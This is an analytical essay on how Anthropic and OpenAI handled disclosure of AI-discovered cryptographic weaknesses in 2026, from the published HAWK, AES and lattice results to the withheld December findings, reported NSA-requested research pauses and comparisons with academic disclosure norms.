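In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do with dangerous discoveries their models had helped make, as well as who could use the models. In July, Anthropic published two new attacks on cryptographic systems in full detail. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but neither would say what they were. Apart from its stock market listing, Anthropic's ownership, legal form and business had changed little in those four months, so something else must explain most of the difference between its two decisions.

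### What Anthropic published in July

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers had entered it in a NIST competition, which in 2022 asked for new signature schemes that could withstand a quantum computer. A large enough quantum computer, if one is built, could break most signatures in use today. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but nobody was using it yet.

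On July 28, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The mathematicians van Gent and Pulles had proved in 2025 that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make the problem much easier, and the model found one in HAWK that nobody had known about. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), this reduced the work needed to recover a key from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸, and perhaps about 2⁸¹, for the smaller of the two versions meant for real use. The designers withdrew HAWK within days. They could have restored the security margin by roughly doubling the size of the keys, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency.

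The second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles data in 10 rounds, and cryptographers often test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's model made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. But the attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take more than a million billion years at a billion messages a second. The attack also doesn't extend to the full 10 rounds.

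Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they helped check it. It also gave advance copies to the US government and companies. On July 28 it released both papers, working code for the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. It held back the details of several smaller results, including an attack on part of a cipher called LEA, because it had not finished checking them.

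The cryptographers who replied on NIST's public forum worried more about unchecked claims than about misuse. Daniel Apon wrote within hours that the HAWK result held up, and called for a common standard for judging AI-generated attacks before they overwhelmed human reviewers. Markku-Juhani Saarinen wanted every such attack to come with a computer-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Both proposals would mean publishing more detail.

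An anonymous preprint dated July 17 had already described another attack on HAWK. Hengyi Luo later claimed the preprint on the forum and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with little human guidance. It was weaker than Anthropic's attack. For the version described above, it left a lattice problem in 385 dimensions, compared with 257 for Anthropic's. Anthropic and Luo both published their attacks in full. Anthropic had given HAWK's designers at least four weeks' notice, but it is unclear whether Luo also warned them.

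Anthropic ended its July announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model broke a system people relied on, a question the company had not yet had to answer.

### A third case in November

On November 16, Anthropic gave outside cryptographers several results about the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main standards NIST has adopted to replace older cryptography. It published four papers two weeks later. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that by then people on social media were falsely claiming that AI had broken RSA.

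One paper described a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice that the standards use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would require vastly more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough. The result still shows that making these systems larger in a certain way would add less security than cryptographers had thought. The other papers strengthened the case for lattice cryptography.

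CIRG advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. It also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put in. Cryptographers can learn something useful about a system from a failed attack, but only if they hear about it.

### What the companies kept back

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, working on its own with models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which the internet relies. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so fixing a program's code would not remove them. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, had restricted access to the findings,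 and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography.

The NSA had already issued a public warning on December 2, telling operators of systems that handle classified information to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use. In a separate statement with two other US bodies, it said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call for faster migration (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

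None of them named the affected method, but Valsorda, an engineer who maintains widely used cryptographic software, worked out a likely answer the same day in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). The NSA had told organizations to look for several older methods. The list included elliptic curves other than two large ones, but not RSA. Elliptic curves are the mathematical basis of much of the web's encryption. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common kind, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". No official has confirmed this.

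If Valsorda is right, the NSA's warning showed attackers where to look. The NSA had to reveal some of this, because organizations need to know which methods to replace. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, the companies held back the product hazard, while the NSA released part of the attention hazard so that defenders could act.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that this compromise served the public badly. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published a short statement on December 3 that named no algorithms. Academic cryptographers mostly kept quiet, and Soghoian understands that those who know the details have had to promise secrecy. Without reliable information, companies may rush their upgrades and cause new failures.

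### The reported pause

The strongest claims about government control come from anonymous sources. As of December 7, 2026, the evidence stood as follows.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography in use | The companies' joint statement | Confirmed |
| They told the government and consulted it on disclosure | The companies' joint statement | Confirmed |
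| The weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves | Valsorda's inference and an unnamed source of the security expert Bruce Schneier | Unconfirmed |
| The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause cryptography research | Anonymous sources in several news reports | Reported |
| Google paused its research too | Anonymous sources | Reported |
| The NSA has proposed security clearances for researchers and a first look at findings | Anonymous sources | Reported |

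The *New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (as described in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Three days later, Reuters reported that Google had also paused (carried by Geo News, 2026, as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had been waiting since October and that Google's work had almost stopped in November.

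VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gave a different account the same day, reporting that the administration had asked the companies to pause but that it was unclear whether all of them had. VandeHei also wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they might with enough computing power. That is less alarming than the claim by Schneier's source that a common curve was broken. The accounts may be compatible, because cryptographers call a system "broken" when an attack beats its promised security, even if nobody can carry it out in practice.

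Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, dates the pauses to October and November but puts the order to stop in the week of the NSA's warning. These dates conflict unless the NSA gave more than one order.

The companies have not made clear whether there was a pause. Their joint statement doesn't mention one and defends continued testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming one on a December 6 podcast, when he said the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research and who sees the results. Anthropic published its lattice papers on November 30, so any pause that began in October evidently didn't stop it from publishing some of its cryptography research.

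### Why the decisions differed

| Anthropic's finding | Was the system in use? | Could anyone attack it in practice? | Who knew first | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | No | Only a small test version | Designers, US government, companies | Paper and code |
| Seven-round AES, July | Only the full cipher | No | US government, companies | Paper and the model's reasoning |
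| Lattices, November | Yes | No | Outside cryptographers | Four papers |
| Undisclosed weaknesses, December | Yes | Not immediately, according to officials | US government | Only that they exist |

The danger of a practical attack explains Anthropic's choices in all four cases better than whether a system is in use. Anthropic published the lattice attack even though people already rely on the standards. Nobody could use the three published results against a working system, while the undisclosed weaknesses were serious enough for the NSA to tell organizations to abandon older methods quickly. We would expect these choices from a company that judges each result by the harm it could do.

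The companies and the government made an announcement because a replacement already existed. NIST had adopted standards based on different mathematics, so they could tell people what to do without revealing the flaw. But replacing cryptography is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will take years.

Commey's model of the race between attackers and defenders shows how this delay could matter even if the companies never publish the method. If attackers take an average of 12 months to find the weakness themselves, a defender that needs an average of seven months to migrate has a 63 percent chance of finishing first (12/(12 + 7)), while one that needs an average of three years has a 25 percent chance. These times are guesses, but the example shows why keeping the method secret would be of limited use without a public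 warning to migrate.

Government pressure is harder to rule out. The US government saw the HAWK and AES results before publication and apparently let them go ahead, so consulting it did not always lead to secrecy. In its July announcement, Anthropic also treated attacks with real-world effects as a separate problem, which suggests it was already inclined to handle them differently. But according to VandeHei, private talks with the administration had been going on since the summer, so the company may not have reached that view alone. As with IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis, outsiders can't separate the company's judgment from the government's.

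The NSA's motives are also unclear because it both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". By telling everyone to abandon the older methods, the NSA gave up some opportunity to exploit them, which suggests a protective motive. Yet keeping the attack secret preserves an advantage against foreign systems that are slow to migrate. The M-209 researchers deferred to the same agency, but they never warned the people whose messages could be read.

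Legal form explains little. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation in both July and December. OpenAI has the same form and made the same choice. If Reuters is right, so did Google, which belongs to an ordinary company. Anthropic and OpenAI were dealing with the same agency, so their matching choices aren't two independent tests of how companies behave.

Commercial secrecy could have played a part, since keeping the methods private also hides from rivals how the models found the weaknesses. The announcement still gave both companies credit for the discovery, so they lost less by staying silent than an academic would have. But they also told the government, which warned everyone, and they promised to limit what their own customers could do. A firm protecting only its research advantage would have had no reason to do any of this. A better test will be whether the companies publish the methods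 once most important systems have moved to the new standards, as they should be willing to do if their motive was caution.

### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in *Fortune* on December 4 for disclosing attacks carefully but against slowing the research that finds them. She reasoned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not prevent adversaries from making them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an obvious interest in being free to continue this research, cited the article in their joint statement.

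The argument depends partly on how far ahead the American companies are. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. On those figures, the delay equals about two-thirds of the company's lead. The comparison is rough, because the 90 days measures models' general ability, while the pause affects only one subject. But Luo's attack on HAWK shows that a researcher outside the companies can sometimes find a similar result with one of their models.

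VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worried instead that China might steal the companies' work. If a company can't keep its research secure, an adversary could copy a finished attack that would otherwise have taken it years to find. That risk might call for better security and fewer people with access, rather than stopping the research. The small team described by the *New York Times* would be a version of that approach.

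A pause also stops useful tests. The government wants everyone to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA quickly, and the companies that reportedly paused are among those best able to look for flaws in them. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice systems, and CIRG treated some of Anthropic's results as meaningful evidence of security. If such work stops, organizations may replace a weak system with one that nobody has tested as thoroughly as possible.

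### What an academic group could have done

If university cryptographers had found the HAWK attack, they would probably have published it too. NIST runs its competition in public so that people will attack the candidates. In 2022 two academics, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, published an attack that broke another candidate, SIKE, far more completely than Anthropic broke HAWK. An academic group would not have had to warn the designers or the government first, though warning the designers is a common courtesy.

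It would also have been free to publish the December findings, unless a grant required it to consult an agency first. As with the H5N1 papers, the government's main way to prevent publication would have been to classify the work, but it can't normally classify privately funded work outside a patent application. The 1981 review scheme was voluntary and ended decades ago.

Academic habits would still have encouraged caution. The Graz researchers who found Meltdown waited for the chipmakers to prepare fixes before publishing, although nobody could have forced them to wait. But no single company can fix an elliptic curve used by thousands of programs, so the group would have had to warn NIST, the NSA or a few large technology companies and hope they acted.

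A university group would also have found it harder to warn the public while keeping the attack secret. The NSA could urge organizations to migrate without explaining why, and eight large companies supported it. To persuade people to abandon a trusted method, professors would probably have had to publish at least part of the attack or ask an agency to vouch for them. Either choice would make them look different from Anthropic and OpenAI, even if they were equally worried about harm.

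Academics might be less free to publish if the NSA adopts the rules that Reuters describes. Security clearances would shut out many foreign researchers, and one source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. If they covered only AI companies, a professor could publish an attack that a company's researchers would have to show to the NSA first.
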